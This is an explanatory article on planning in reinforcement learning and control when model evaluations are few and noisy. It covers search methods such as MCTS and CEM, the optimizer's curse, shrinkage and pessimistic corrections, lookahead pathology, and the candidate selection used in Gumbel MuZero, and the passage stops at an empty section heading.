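# Planning with few, noisy model evaluations: methods that correct for model error, and what is known of their limits

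## What does a planner ask of its model, and how can the answers be wrong?

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a planner chooses a course of action using a model that predicts how each candidate would turn out. The model is imperfect, and the planner can use it only a limited number of times before acting. Planners usually carry out the candidate with the best score, but the model's errors often make that candidate look better than it is. Researchers have proposed correcting for this by comparing several models, planning for the worst plausible one, looking less far ahead, or using the model only where it seems accurate.

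### Basic terms

A hospital delivery robot must carry a parcel from the loading dock to a ward. It can take the main corridor, cross the courtyard or go through the basement. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and which floor the lift is on. An action is one move. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, such as −1 for every minute spent. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for this work.

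The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from starting in state s and following that policy.

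*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that in reinforcement learning, a model in the narrow sense is a learned transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward predictor. Other researchers use "world model" more loosely, for any general-purpose simulator. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy, and a planner is the procedure that carries out this computation.

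A model evaluation is one query to the model, for a simulated step, a whole simulated run or a score. The evaluation budget is the number of evaluations the planner may use before it acts. A plan's predicted value is the return the model assigns to it, and its true value is the average return it earns when the robot executes it. Regret is the true value lost by executing the chosen plan instead of the best available one.

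### Two ways to search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) suits problems with a fixed menu of actions, such as board games. It grows a tree with the current state at the root and possible actions as branches, by repeating four steps:

1. Select. The planner walks down the tree from the root. At each state it takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the average value found so far for action a, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s,a) counts the times the planner has tried the action there, and c is a constant.
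2. Expand. When the walk reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it.
3. Evaluate. The planner estimates the value of the new state, either by simulating onwards or by applying a learned value function.
4. Back up. The planner carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average and the visit count of every action on it.

The square-root term raises the scores of actions that have been tried less often. Suppose one action averages 0.6 after eight tries and another averages 0.5 after two, with c = 0.5. Their selection scores are 0.87 and 1.04, so the next walk takes the second action despite its lower average. When the budget runs out, the planner chooses among the actions at the root using the results recorded in the tree.

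This rule has to try every action once before it can compare them, so it can't work when there are more actions than evaluations. AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, therefore weight the bonus by the output of a policy network, a neural network that predicts which moves are good before the search tries them. Papers on MCTS state budgets in simulations, where one simulation is one pass through the four steps. It is natural to count each simulation as one model evaluation, though a pass that plays on to the end of a game takes many simulated steps.

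The cross-entropy method (CEM) suits continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, which cannot be listed one by one. The planner samples a batch of plans from a bell-shaped probability distribution over whole action sequences. It runs each plan through the model, scores the outcome, and keeps the best few. It then refits the distribution to those few and samples again, which narrows the search to a promising region. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used CEM to control real robot arms, scoring each plan by the distance between the model's prediction and an image of the goal. Its planner returns the mean of the last distribution, a plan that it may never have scored.

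One evaluation in CEM is one scored plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard settings for DINO-WM on Push-T. DINO-WM is a model that predicts compressed image features instead of pixels, and Push-T is a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. In each planning round, the planner samples 300 plans and keeps 30, and it does this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 scored plans.

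Papers do not always count model evaluations in the same unit, and this can make a large difference to the totals. *Qantara* (2026) counts passes through the prediction network. Its planner samples 300 plans at a time, each plan has five steps, and each step takes four passes, so one iteration takes 6,000 passes and 30 iterations take 180,000. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) counts every simulated step of every candidate plan, and reports 25,600 evaluations per decision for the V-JEPA 2 planner and 1,430 for its own. To compare either paper's counts with a number of scored plans, one has to divide them by the number of passes or simulated steps per plan.

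### Replanning

In model-predictive control (MPC), a planner executes only the first action of its plan, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. This limits the damage from a poor model. Errors accumulate over a long simulated run because each prediction becomes the input to the next, but each new observation replaces the predicted state with the real one.

The benefit of replanning can be modest. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested visual models on simulated robot tasks with distant goals. Planning once using the model's predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes, and replanning from new observations raised this to 30%.

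Replanning also does not correct one fault of fixed action sequences. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, going up leads with equal probability to one of two states. The right second move is up in one state and down in the other. The right move gives a reward of 30 and the wrong one gives nothing. Going down at the start gives a certain reward of 20. A planner that must fix both moves in advance values going up at only 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for seeing the state before its second move correctly values going up at 30. Replanning after the first move does not help the first planner, because it has already gone down.

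How often a planner replans depends partly on how much computation replanning takes. The robot-arm planner in *V-JEPA 2* replans after every action. The standard DINO-WM planner executes its full plan and replans at most twice. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a robot controller built on a video model, commits to two seconds of movement at a time on its real two-armed robot, specifically to save computation.

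### How many evaluations planners get

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, trained a variant of MuZero with two simulations per move, among the smallest budgets in the literature. Their study also covers full-size Go, where a position offers up to 362 actions, but the trained Go agents had 800 simulations per move when the researchers measured their strength. On the Atari video games, the agents used two simulations per move in both training and play. *MiniZero* (2023) increases the number of simulations from 2 to 200 over a single training run.

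Some robotics planners also use small evaluation budgets. *WA-JEPA* (2026) refines one plan in four stages instead of comparing many candidates, and evaluates the model once per stage. It reaches 96% success on Push-T in about 32 milliseconds per plan. Alrasheed and colleagues used a model to choose among eight actions proposed by a separate robot policy, which raised that policy's success from 65% to 77% over 16 tasks. For larger budgets in games, ÚFAL's university course slides, *NPFL139, Lecture 12*, reproduce MuZero's planning results with their search settings.

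| Planner and task | Evaluations per decision | Time per decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero variant, Atari, smallest setting | 2 simulations | not given | Danihelka and colleagues |
| WA-JEPA, Push-T | 4 model evaluations | 0.03 seconds | *WA-JEPA* |
| Model choosing among a robot policy's proposals | 8 candidates | not given | Alrasheed and colleagues |
| MuZero, Atari | 50 simulations | not given | Danihelka and colleagues |
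| MuZero, Go | 800 simulations | 0.1 seconds | ÚFAL |
| Cosmos video model, robot arm | 800 scored plans | 4 minutes | *V-JEPA 2* |
| V-JEPA 2 model, robot arm | 8,000 scored plans | 16 seconds | *V-JEPA 2* |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 9,000 scored plans per round | not given | Yin and colleagues |

Relative to this range, "a handful" of evaluations means two to a few dozen. The table also shows that the number of evaluations is a poor guide to how long they take. Eight hundred evaluations take a tenth of a second in Go and four minutes with a video model. At the video model's rate, the robot would need over an hour to pick up one object and put it down elsewhere.

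Slow models are the most common reason for a small budget. The video model in *World Action Planner* (2026) takes 17 seconds to generate 20 frames, and a local search with it takes two to three minutes. *DreamPlan* (2026) reports that rolling out each candidate in a video model and having a language model judge the results took thousands of seconds per decision for a marginal gain.

Even a fast model may be too slow if the environment changes during planning. *Cosmos Policy* takes about five seconds to plan each stretch of movement, which its developers say limits its use in dynamic tasks. *Valdi* (2026) runs more than ten planning cycles per second on one consumer graphics card, partly because each step of its model covers three steps of the environment. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests planners under execution deadlines and response delays, which success rates measured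 without timing don't reflect.

Language models are even more expensive to evaluate. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses them to simulate computer environments such as a terminal or a website, and each simulated record costs 1 to 68 cents and takes 11 to 49 seconds. At those prices, the 9,000 evaluations a visual planner uses in one round of planning would cost between $90 and about $6,100. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which plans the use of paid tools, rules out tree search because its agents respond slowly and can write anything into a tool call, so the number of possible actions is unlimited. Its planner simulates a single future instead.

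### How a prediction goes wrong

Suppose the hospital robot's true average times are 10 minutes by the corridor, 12 across the courtyard and 20 through the basement, where it has to wait for a porter to open a fire door. Its map, a model learned from past drives, gives the first two times correctly. None of those drives went through the basement, so the map estimates that time from the route's length alone, at 7 minutes.

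The robot simulates the corridor three times and gets 8, 13 and 9 minutes, because the simulated lift's arrival time varies. This variation is sampling noise, which averages out as the robot evaluates the same route again. For the basement it gets 6, 8 and 7 minutes, but the true time is 20. A thousand more simulations would only bring the average closer to 7. This gap is systematic error, which repeating the evaluation does not remove. The robot chooses the basement, and a larger budget would only have made it more confident in that wrong choice. Its regret is 10 minutes.

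*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) groups the causes of such errors by what would reduce them.

Some uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world itself. The lift is on different floors on different days, and further study can't change that. A model that simulates this randomness passes it on to the planner as sampling noise. Many models instead predict only the average next state, which can mislead the planner even when the average is exactly right. If the lift is on the ground floor half the time and on the eighth floor the other half, the average puts it on the fourth, where it never is. A robot might then plan on meeting a deadline that it would miss half the time.

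The basement estimate is a case of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the model that comes from limited training. A few drives through the basement would correct it. *Cosmos Policy* had this problem with its first model, which had learned only from demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, and could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. The developers then trained the model further on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, and its predictions improved. Planning with the improved model scored 12.5 points higher on two difficult tasks than the same robot policy without planning. The planner also queries the model three times per candidate action and makes five value estimates for each predicted state, then combines the 15 estimates in a way that limits the effect of outliers. This reduces sampling noise, but it could not have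 made up for the failures missing from the original training data.

Model inadequacy is the error that remains in the best model of a given class, however much data it has. Suppose the courtyard gate is open in the morning and locked in the afternoon, so the route takes 8 minutes before noon and 16 after. The map stores only one travel time per route. With unlimited data, that time converges to 12 minutes, which is wrong both morning and afternoon, and every morning the robot takes the 10-minute corridor and loses two minutes. Talvitie and colleagues give as examples a model designed on the assumption that the variables it predicts are independent, and a neural network with too few nodes for the function it has to represent. Only a more expressive model reduces this error, and using one is not always practical.

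The planner gets only a score of 7 minutes, which does not show whether it is accurate, thrown off by chance, based on too little data, or wrong because of something the map cannot represent. The size of an error also does not determine how much harm it does. If the map added five minutes to every route, the robot would still choose correctly, because it only needs the scores to be in the right order. The basement error is harmful because it puts the worst route at the top of the list, and a search for the best score tends to find such routes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that planners that sample and rank actions can exploit the model's errors by favouring actions whose returns the model overestimates.

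## Why does the best-looking plan tend to be overrated?

The hospital robot took the basement route because its map was badly wrong about it. But a planner tends to overrate the plan it picks even when its model is right, on average, about every plan.

Suppose five routes to the ward each take 10 minutes. The robot's estimate for each route has a random error with a standard deviation of one minute, and is as often too high as too low. The robot takes the route with the lowest estimate. That estimate is too high only if all five are, which happens once in 32 trips. The lowest estimate averages about 8.8 minutes, but the trip takes 10.

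The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Economists already knew a version of it from auctions, called the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil lease that is worth the same to all of them, the winner is usually the company that overestimated its value most. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) derives both effects from the same formula.

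### Deriving the overestimate

Write v for a plan's true value and e for the model's error, so that the predicted value is p = v + e. Assume that the error averages zero for any plan picked out beforehand. Call the plan with the highest predicted value "chosen" and the plan with the highest true value "best". Then

p(chosen) ≥ p(best),

because otherwise the planner would have taken the best plan. The average of p(best) is v(best), since the errors had no part in making that plan the best. So the chosen plan's predicted value averages at least v(best), while its true value can never exceed v(best). Subtracting v(chosen) from both sides and averaging gives

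average overestimate ≥ average regret ≥ 0.

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this form of the inequality for a self-driving planner. It holds whatever the distribution of the errors, and whether or not they are independent. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, and relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning.

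To find out how large the overestimate is, one has to assume more. If all N plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan is simply the one with the largest error. All N errors lie below x with probability Φ(x/σ)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the largest error is therefore σ times

m(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

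where φ is the normal density. This comes to 1.16σ for five plans, 1.54σ for ten, 2.51σ for a hundred and 3.24σ for a thousand. The growth is slow, so a small budget offers little protection: nearly half of the overestimate at a thousand plans is already there at ten.

### How much the errors can cost

Overrating a plan does no harm in itself. The overestimate is largest when all the plans are equally good, but regret is then zero because no other choice would have been better. The figures below come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a mistake in their original simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. The original simulation gave an overestimate of only 0.22 when the gap between neighbouring true values was 1. The last column is derived from their results, since every wrong choice loses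 at least one gap.

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best | Average regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

Regret is highest at intermediate gaps, where the errors are large enough to change the order of the plans and the order still matters.

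The errors at just two plans limit the regret of any single decision. Rearranging p(chosen) ≥ p(best) gives

v(best) − v(chosen) ≤ e(chosen) − e(best).

The hospital robot's map underestimated the travel time through the basement by 13 minutes and was right about the corridor, so the bound on regret is 13 minutes. The actual regret was 10 minutes. Errors in the courtyard estimate don't affect the bound.

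This makes a model's average accuracy a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it. A model can be accurate on 999 plans out of a thousand, and the planner can still pick the thousandth because the model overrates it. But an error that all plans share, such as five extra minutes on every route, cancels out of the bound. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DINO-WM to score segments of recorded demonstrations as candidate plans. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, about half of the squared prediction error was shared by all the candidates for a task. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, it was 64%.

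Nobody knows the two errors before the robot acts, but it is possible to limit their average difference. In the worst case the chosen plan has the largest error of all N and the best plan has the smallest. Jia and colleagues use this to show that

average regret ≤ 2σ√(2 log N),

with the natural logarithm. Here σ describes errors that are "sub-Gaussian", which means that the average of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. Roughly, extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound takes three steps:

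1. For positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is one of the N exponentials, so it is no greater than their sum. Its average is therefore at most N·exp(λ²σ²/2).
2. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ, the average of the largest error is at most (log N)/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N).
3. By the same argument, the smallest error averages no less than −σ√(2 log N). The difference between the two is at most twice σ√(2 log N).

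The upper bound on regret is 3.6σ for five plans and 7.4σ for a thousand, but actual regret can be far lower. For Smith and Winkler's three options, the bound is 2.96, but the average regret at a gap of 1 is between 0.27 and 0.54.

The bound holds even if the errors depend on one another, but it requires the candidates to be fixed in advance and the errors to average zero and be independent of the true values. CEM does not fix its candidates in advance. It samples new ones around the plans it keeps, which may have scored highly because of errors. Jia and colleagues add that the errors of real visual models have a nonzero average, depend on the action, and grow with distance from the training data. They therefore use the bound to form hypotheses about CEM, which they test separately.

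Their measurements on Metaworld go in the direction the theory suggests. The planner there looks for the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. DINO-WM overestimated this distance by a median of 0.58 for a known working solution, and by 0.23 for the demonstration that best matched the task. When the planner picked the demonstration with the shortest predicted distance out of 100, the overestimate fell to 0.14. When it picked from CEM's final candidates in the same way, the model underestimated the distance by 0.29. The model was therefore too pessimistic about good plans but too optimistic about the plan the search selected. A larger search can then reduce the predicted distance without reducing the real one, which Jia and colleagues also tested.

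### What repetition can fix

How much repeated evaluation helps depends on the mix of sampling noise and systematic error. Let s be the standard deviation of the sampling noise and b that of the systematic error, counting only the part that differs from plan to plan. After n evaluations of the same plan,

total variance = s²/n + b².

With s = 1 and b = 0.5, the standard deviation of the total error is 1.12 after one evaluation, 0.71 after four, 0.56 after sixteen and 0.51 after a hundred. It can't fall below 0.5, however many evaluations the planner runs. If the planner is choosing among ten equally good plans, its average overestimate falls from 1.72 with one evaluation each to 0.86 with sixteen, and can't fall below 0.77.

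Arbuzov's model of panels of judges also shows this limit. Judges who share a bias make correlated errors, and if the correlation is ρ, k judges are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging reduces their noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, so their verdicts become much more consistent but hardly less biased. Repeated evaluations of one plan behave the same way because they share its systematic error. In the example above, ρ is 0.2, so sixteen evaluations are equivalent to four independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only five.

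### When a correction changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust the estimates with Bayesian statistics. Before looking at any prediction, the planner assumes that true values are spread around a mean μ with variance τ². This assumption is the prior. If a plan's prediction is y, with error variance s², the best estimate of its true value is the posterior mean,

μ + w(y − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

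Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards μ. Noisier predictions move a larger share of the way, from almost none when s² is much smaller than τ² to nearly all when s² is much larger.

Suppose that true values and prediction errors both have variance 1, and the planner compares ten plans. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be 2.18 above the mean, but its true value will be only 1.09 above it. Shrinkage corrects for this by multiplying 2.18 by w = 0.5, which gives 1.09. If the prior and the error variances are correct, the posterior mean is the average true value of plans with the same predictions, even when the planner chose them because of those predictions. The chosen plan will therefore be as good as its corrected estimate on average.

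However, this correction often doesn't change which plan is chosen. If all plans have the same prior mean and the same error variance, w is the same for all of them and their order does not change. The planner chooses the same plan, but with a more realistic estimate of its outcome. When prior means are equal, shrinkage can change the choice only if some predictions are more reliable than others.

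A planner that picks the highest score without correcting for model error favours the plans with the noisiest predictions. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, where one bidder estimates its value perfectly. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 512 auctions. Similarly, if a model predicted one plan perfectly and nine equally good plans badly, the planner would almost never choose the first.

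Suppose two plans share a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Plan A has a predicted value of 1.0 with error variance 0.25, and plan B has a predicted value of 1.5 with error variance 1.5. The shrinkage factors are 1/1.25 = 0.8 for A and 1/2.5 = 0.4 for B, so the posterior means are 0.80 and 0.60, and A ranks above B. B would need a prediction above 2.0 to overtake A. But if the errors are independent, the posterior variances are 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability that A is the better plan is only about 59%.

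A common alternative is a lower confidence bound, which lowers each prediction by k standard deviations of its error. This is the simplest form of pessimism, and it needs no prior. The standard deviations here are 0.50 for A and 1.22 for B.

| Score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | B |
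| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | A |

The choice switches from B to A as k rises past about 0.69. Like shrinkage, the lower bound does not change the ranking if all plans are equally uncertain, because it then subtracts the same amount from each. The two methods can disagree when the options are poor. If the predictions are −1.0 for A and −1.5 for B, with the same variances as before, the posterior means are −0.80 and −0.60. Shrinkage therefore prefers B, because a very uncertain prediction of a bad result is weak evidence that the plan is bad. The lower bound with k = 1 gives −1.50 and −2.72 and prefers A. Which method is better depends on whether the planner wants the best average result or protection against a bad one.

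Both methods require an estimate of how reliable each prediction is. In company experiments, this estimate comes from the sample sizes and the spread of the data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies A/B tests at Meta, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. The versions a company launches tend to be those whose measured benefit was too high. The paper's method adds a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment instead of shrinking all results equally. In simulations and on Meta's experiments, it removed more bias than existing methods, and its stated margins of error were more accurate.

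The correction also requires a prior. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving language-model prompts, estimates it from the candidates themselves, giving more weight to those measured more precisely. The noise in its data was larger than the estimated spread of true effects, so the correction was substantial. A planner that has evaluated only five plans can estimate that spread just roughly.

Reliability is the harder problem for a planner with a flawed model, because repeated evaluations reveal only the sampling noise. The hospital robot's three simulated basement trips varied less than its three corridor trips, so the basement estimate appears more reliable, with a standard error of 0.6 minutes against 1.5. Adding one standard error to each average, to make the time estimates more pessimistic, gives 7.6 minutes for the basement and 11.5 for the corridor. This correction widens the basement's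 lead from 3 minutes to almost 4, although the basement trip actually takes 20 minutes. To do better, the robot needs some estimate of its map's systematic error.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

A tree search compares estimates at every level of the tree as well as at the end, so errors have more chances to affect the result. Deeper search still usually improves decisions, but in the early 1980s Nau and Beal independently discovered games in which it makes them worse, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

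Minimax search, the classical method for two-player games, looks ahead a fixed number of moves and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. It then passes the scores back up, taking the highest wherever the player moves and the lowest wherever the opponent does. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) applied it to a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each square of a board holds a 1 with probability 0.38 and otherwise a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until a single square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s.

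Nau calculated how often minimax finds the right move when one of the two moves wins and the other loses. With up to seven moves left in the game, searching deeper tended to help. In longer games, searching deeper increasingly hurt, unless the search came close enough to the end to determine which move wins. Deeper search hurt even though the evaluation function becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, which is the usual reason for expecting it to help.

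Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, trace the effect to single positions. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability 0.1. If both moves win, looking one move ahead misjudges the position only when the function gets both wrong, which has probability 0.01. If one move wins and the other loses, the probability of misjudging the position is 0.09. If both moves lose, a single mistake makes the position look won, so the probability rises to 0.19, nearly twice the 0.1 without looking ahead. This is the optimizer's curse within the tree, because taking the maximum selects whichever losing move the function overrates. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game that either player can win contains positions like this.

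In most games, deeper search helps at enough other positions to make up for them. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, compared the explanations that researchers had offered for the exceptions, using artificial games and three real ones. They identified three conditions that make pathology more likely:

- Many moves are available at each position.
- The evaluation function can return only a few different values.
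- Neighbouring positions have unrelated values, which researchers call low local similarity.

Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* explains how the first two factors work together. At each level, minimax keeps only one of the values below a position, and it discards high and low values first. If there are few distinct values to begin with, only two remain after a few levels, and this happens faster when more moves are available.

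Most real games have high local similarity and correspondingly limited pathology. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' review, the 2010 experiments found pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgames. It appeared throughout kalah, an African board game, once there were enough moves to choose from. It also appeared in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent, so the effect is not confined to two-player games. The review also describes an experiment on the king-and-rook-against-king chess endgame, in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but the decisions better. The errors were similar across the positions at the edge of the search, so the positions stayed in the right order.

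MCTS averages the results below a position instead of taking the maximum or minimum, and this can also fail. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied UCT, the version whose selection rule has the square-root term. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side, and varied the "critical rate", the probability that a move other than a designated correct one turns a won position into a lost one. At a rate of 1, only one move in a won position keeps the win, and at 0 every move does.

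At a critical rate of 1, UCT can provably make worse decisions with more search, even if its evaluation function is perfect. The proof uses a very large exploration constant c, at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for a search of N positions, which makes UCT spread its visits evenly over the tree. Deep in the tree, the proportion of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the averages for the two moves converge and UCT ends up guessing. Model error doesn't cause this, so a better model would not prevent it.

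For a search of 100 positions, the theorem requires the exploration constant c to be about 330, far above normal settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan found the effect at much lower values in their experiments. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations, using imperfect evaluations modelled on those of the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions for every exploration constant and every number of available moves they tried. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves and a high exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

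It is unclear how often this pathology matters outside artificial games. The paper used Stockfish to judge which side was winning, and estimated critical rates above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the chess positions sampled. But the critical rate in chess changes during a game, whereas the paper's artificial games hold it constant. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game. The paper recommends plotting the quality of UCT's decisions against its search budget before using it in a new domain.

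## How should a handful of evaluations be spent?

With 16 evaluations, a planner can't try each of the 362 moves in a Go position even once, let alone repeat evaluations to average out their noise. It has to decide which actions to evaluate and how many evaluations to give each. Much of the work on this problem builds on AlphaZero and its policy network.

### Why AlphaZero's search needs many simulations

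At each step, AlphaZero simulates the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far for action a, π(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, N(a) counts its simulations and N is the total. After the search, AlphaZero picks its move according to the visit counts, and it trains the network to predict the proportions of visits. The network improves only if those proportions make a better policy than the one it started with.

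With few simulations, AlphaZero may never try some moves. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, the exploration constant c is 1.25, and the first move's value averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. AlphaZero counts the value of an untried move as zero, so it tries none of the ten until it has run about 1,800 simulations. If one of them wins outright, a search with 16 simulations will miss it. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that it sometimes tries other moves, but this can make a policy worse if it was already optimal.

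Evaluating only the most probable actions and playing the best of them doesn't solve the problem either, because it can do worse than not planning, even when the evaluations are perfect. In a counterexample by Danihelka and colleagues, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from these probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. A planner that evaluates only the two most probable actions never plays the third, so it always gets 0.

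Grill, Altché and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) that AlphaZero's visit proportions approximate a policy that balances high values against staying close to the network's probabilities. The approximation is poor when simulations are few. Sixteen visits can express probabilities only in sixteenths, and a good move discovered late needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. If the ideal policy stayed fixed during the search, the error in any action's probability would be at most (A − 1)/(A + N) for A actions and N simulations. In Go this bound is 0.31 after 800 simulations but 0.96 after 16, close to the maximum possible error of 1. Grill and colleagues therefore computed the balanced policy directly from the values, which beat AlphaZero on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

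### Drawing the candidates

Danihelka and colleagues went further in Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, which replace most of AlphaZero's rules for choosing actions. The new search is the same for both, although AlphaZero is given an exact simulator of the game and MuZero learns its own model.

The search starts by drawing a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for every action a, for example by computing −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then ranks the actions by g(a) + log π(a), where π(a) is the policy network's probability for a. The top action is a random draw from these probabilities, and the top m actions are m draws without replacement. The search therefore wastes no evaluations on duplicate actions, and any action with a nonzero probability can become a candidate.

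In the counterexample, two draws without replacement include the valuable third action 49% of the time, compared with 36% for draws with replacement. A planner that plays the third action whenever it is drawn without replacement would earn 0.49 on average, more than twice what the network earns alone.

### Sequential halving

The planner must next divide its budget among the candidates. Mathematicians study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. AlphaZero's selection rule comes from a version in which every pull costs money, so the gambler wants to avoid bad machines throughout. A planner loses nothing by simulating a bad action, because only the action it finally carries out matters. The regret of that one choice is called simple regret.

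Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh published in 2013, is designed to keep simple regret low. It divides n simulations equally among log₂ m rounds, where m is the number of candidates. In each round it gives every remaining candidate the same number of simulations, then drops the worse half. With 16 simulations and four candidates, there are two rounds of eight simulations. Each candidate gets two in the first round, and the best two get four each in the second.

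To rank the candidates, Gumbel MuZero uses

g(a) + log π(a) + (50 + M) · k · Q(a),

where Q(a) is the average value on a scale from 0 to 1, M is the number of visits to the most visited action, and k is a constant, set to 1 for board games and 0.1 for Atari. The random numbers are the ones drawn at the start. The table works through an invented case with k = 0.1.

| Action | π(a) | g(a) + log π(a) | Average after 2 | Score | Average after 6 | Final score |
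|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.40 | 1.59 | – | – |
| B | 0.2 | −0.71 | 0.60 | 2.41 | 0.62 | 2.76 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.91 | 0.50 | 0.69 | – | – |
| D | 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.70 | 2.44 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

D leads after the first round, but four more simulations lower its average and the planner chooses B. An equal split would have given every action four simulations. Halving gives B and D six each, which reduces the standard error of their averages from 0.50 to 0.41 times the standard deviation of a single simulation. But the first cut uses only two simulations per action, which gives a standard error of 0.71 on the same scale, so bad luck can eliminate a good action.

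No method can avoid such mistakes entirely. *Box Thirding* (2026), which proposes another method for this problem, cites a lower bound by Carpentier and Locatelli on the chance of picking the wrong option. On the hardest problems, this chance is at least about exp(−C·T/(H log₂ N)), where T is the budget, N is the number of options, C is a constant, and H grows as the gaps between true values shrink. The chance of error can fall exponentially with the budget, but more slowly when there are more options.

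This favours a short list of candidates, but the list can be too short. In 9×9 Go with 200 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero learned more slowly with four candidates than with more. Danihelka and colleagues used up to 16 candidates in their other Go experiments.

### Values for actions never tried

After choosing its move, the program must train its policy network, but most actions have no evaluations. Using visit proportions as the training target would give these actions a probability of zero, even though the search produced no evidence about them. Gumbel MuZero instead fills in each missing value with an estimate of the current policy's average value. It then multiplies each action's old probability by the exponential of its weighted value and rescales the results to sum to 1.

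Suppose the planner in the counterexample evaluated the first and third actions, and the weight on values is 2. The second action was not evaluated, so it gets the policy's average value, 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.21, 0.18 and 0.61, which raises the policy's value from 0.2 to 0.61. Training on visit proportions, with one visit to each evaluated action, would have moved the probabilities toward 0.5, 0 and 0.5, ruling out the second action even though it was never evaluated.

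The program estimates the policy's average value by combining the value network's prediction with the values of the visited actions, weighting each visited action by its policy probability.

### What the guarantee requires

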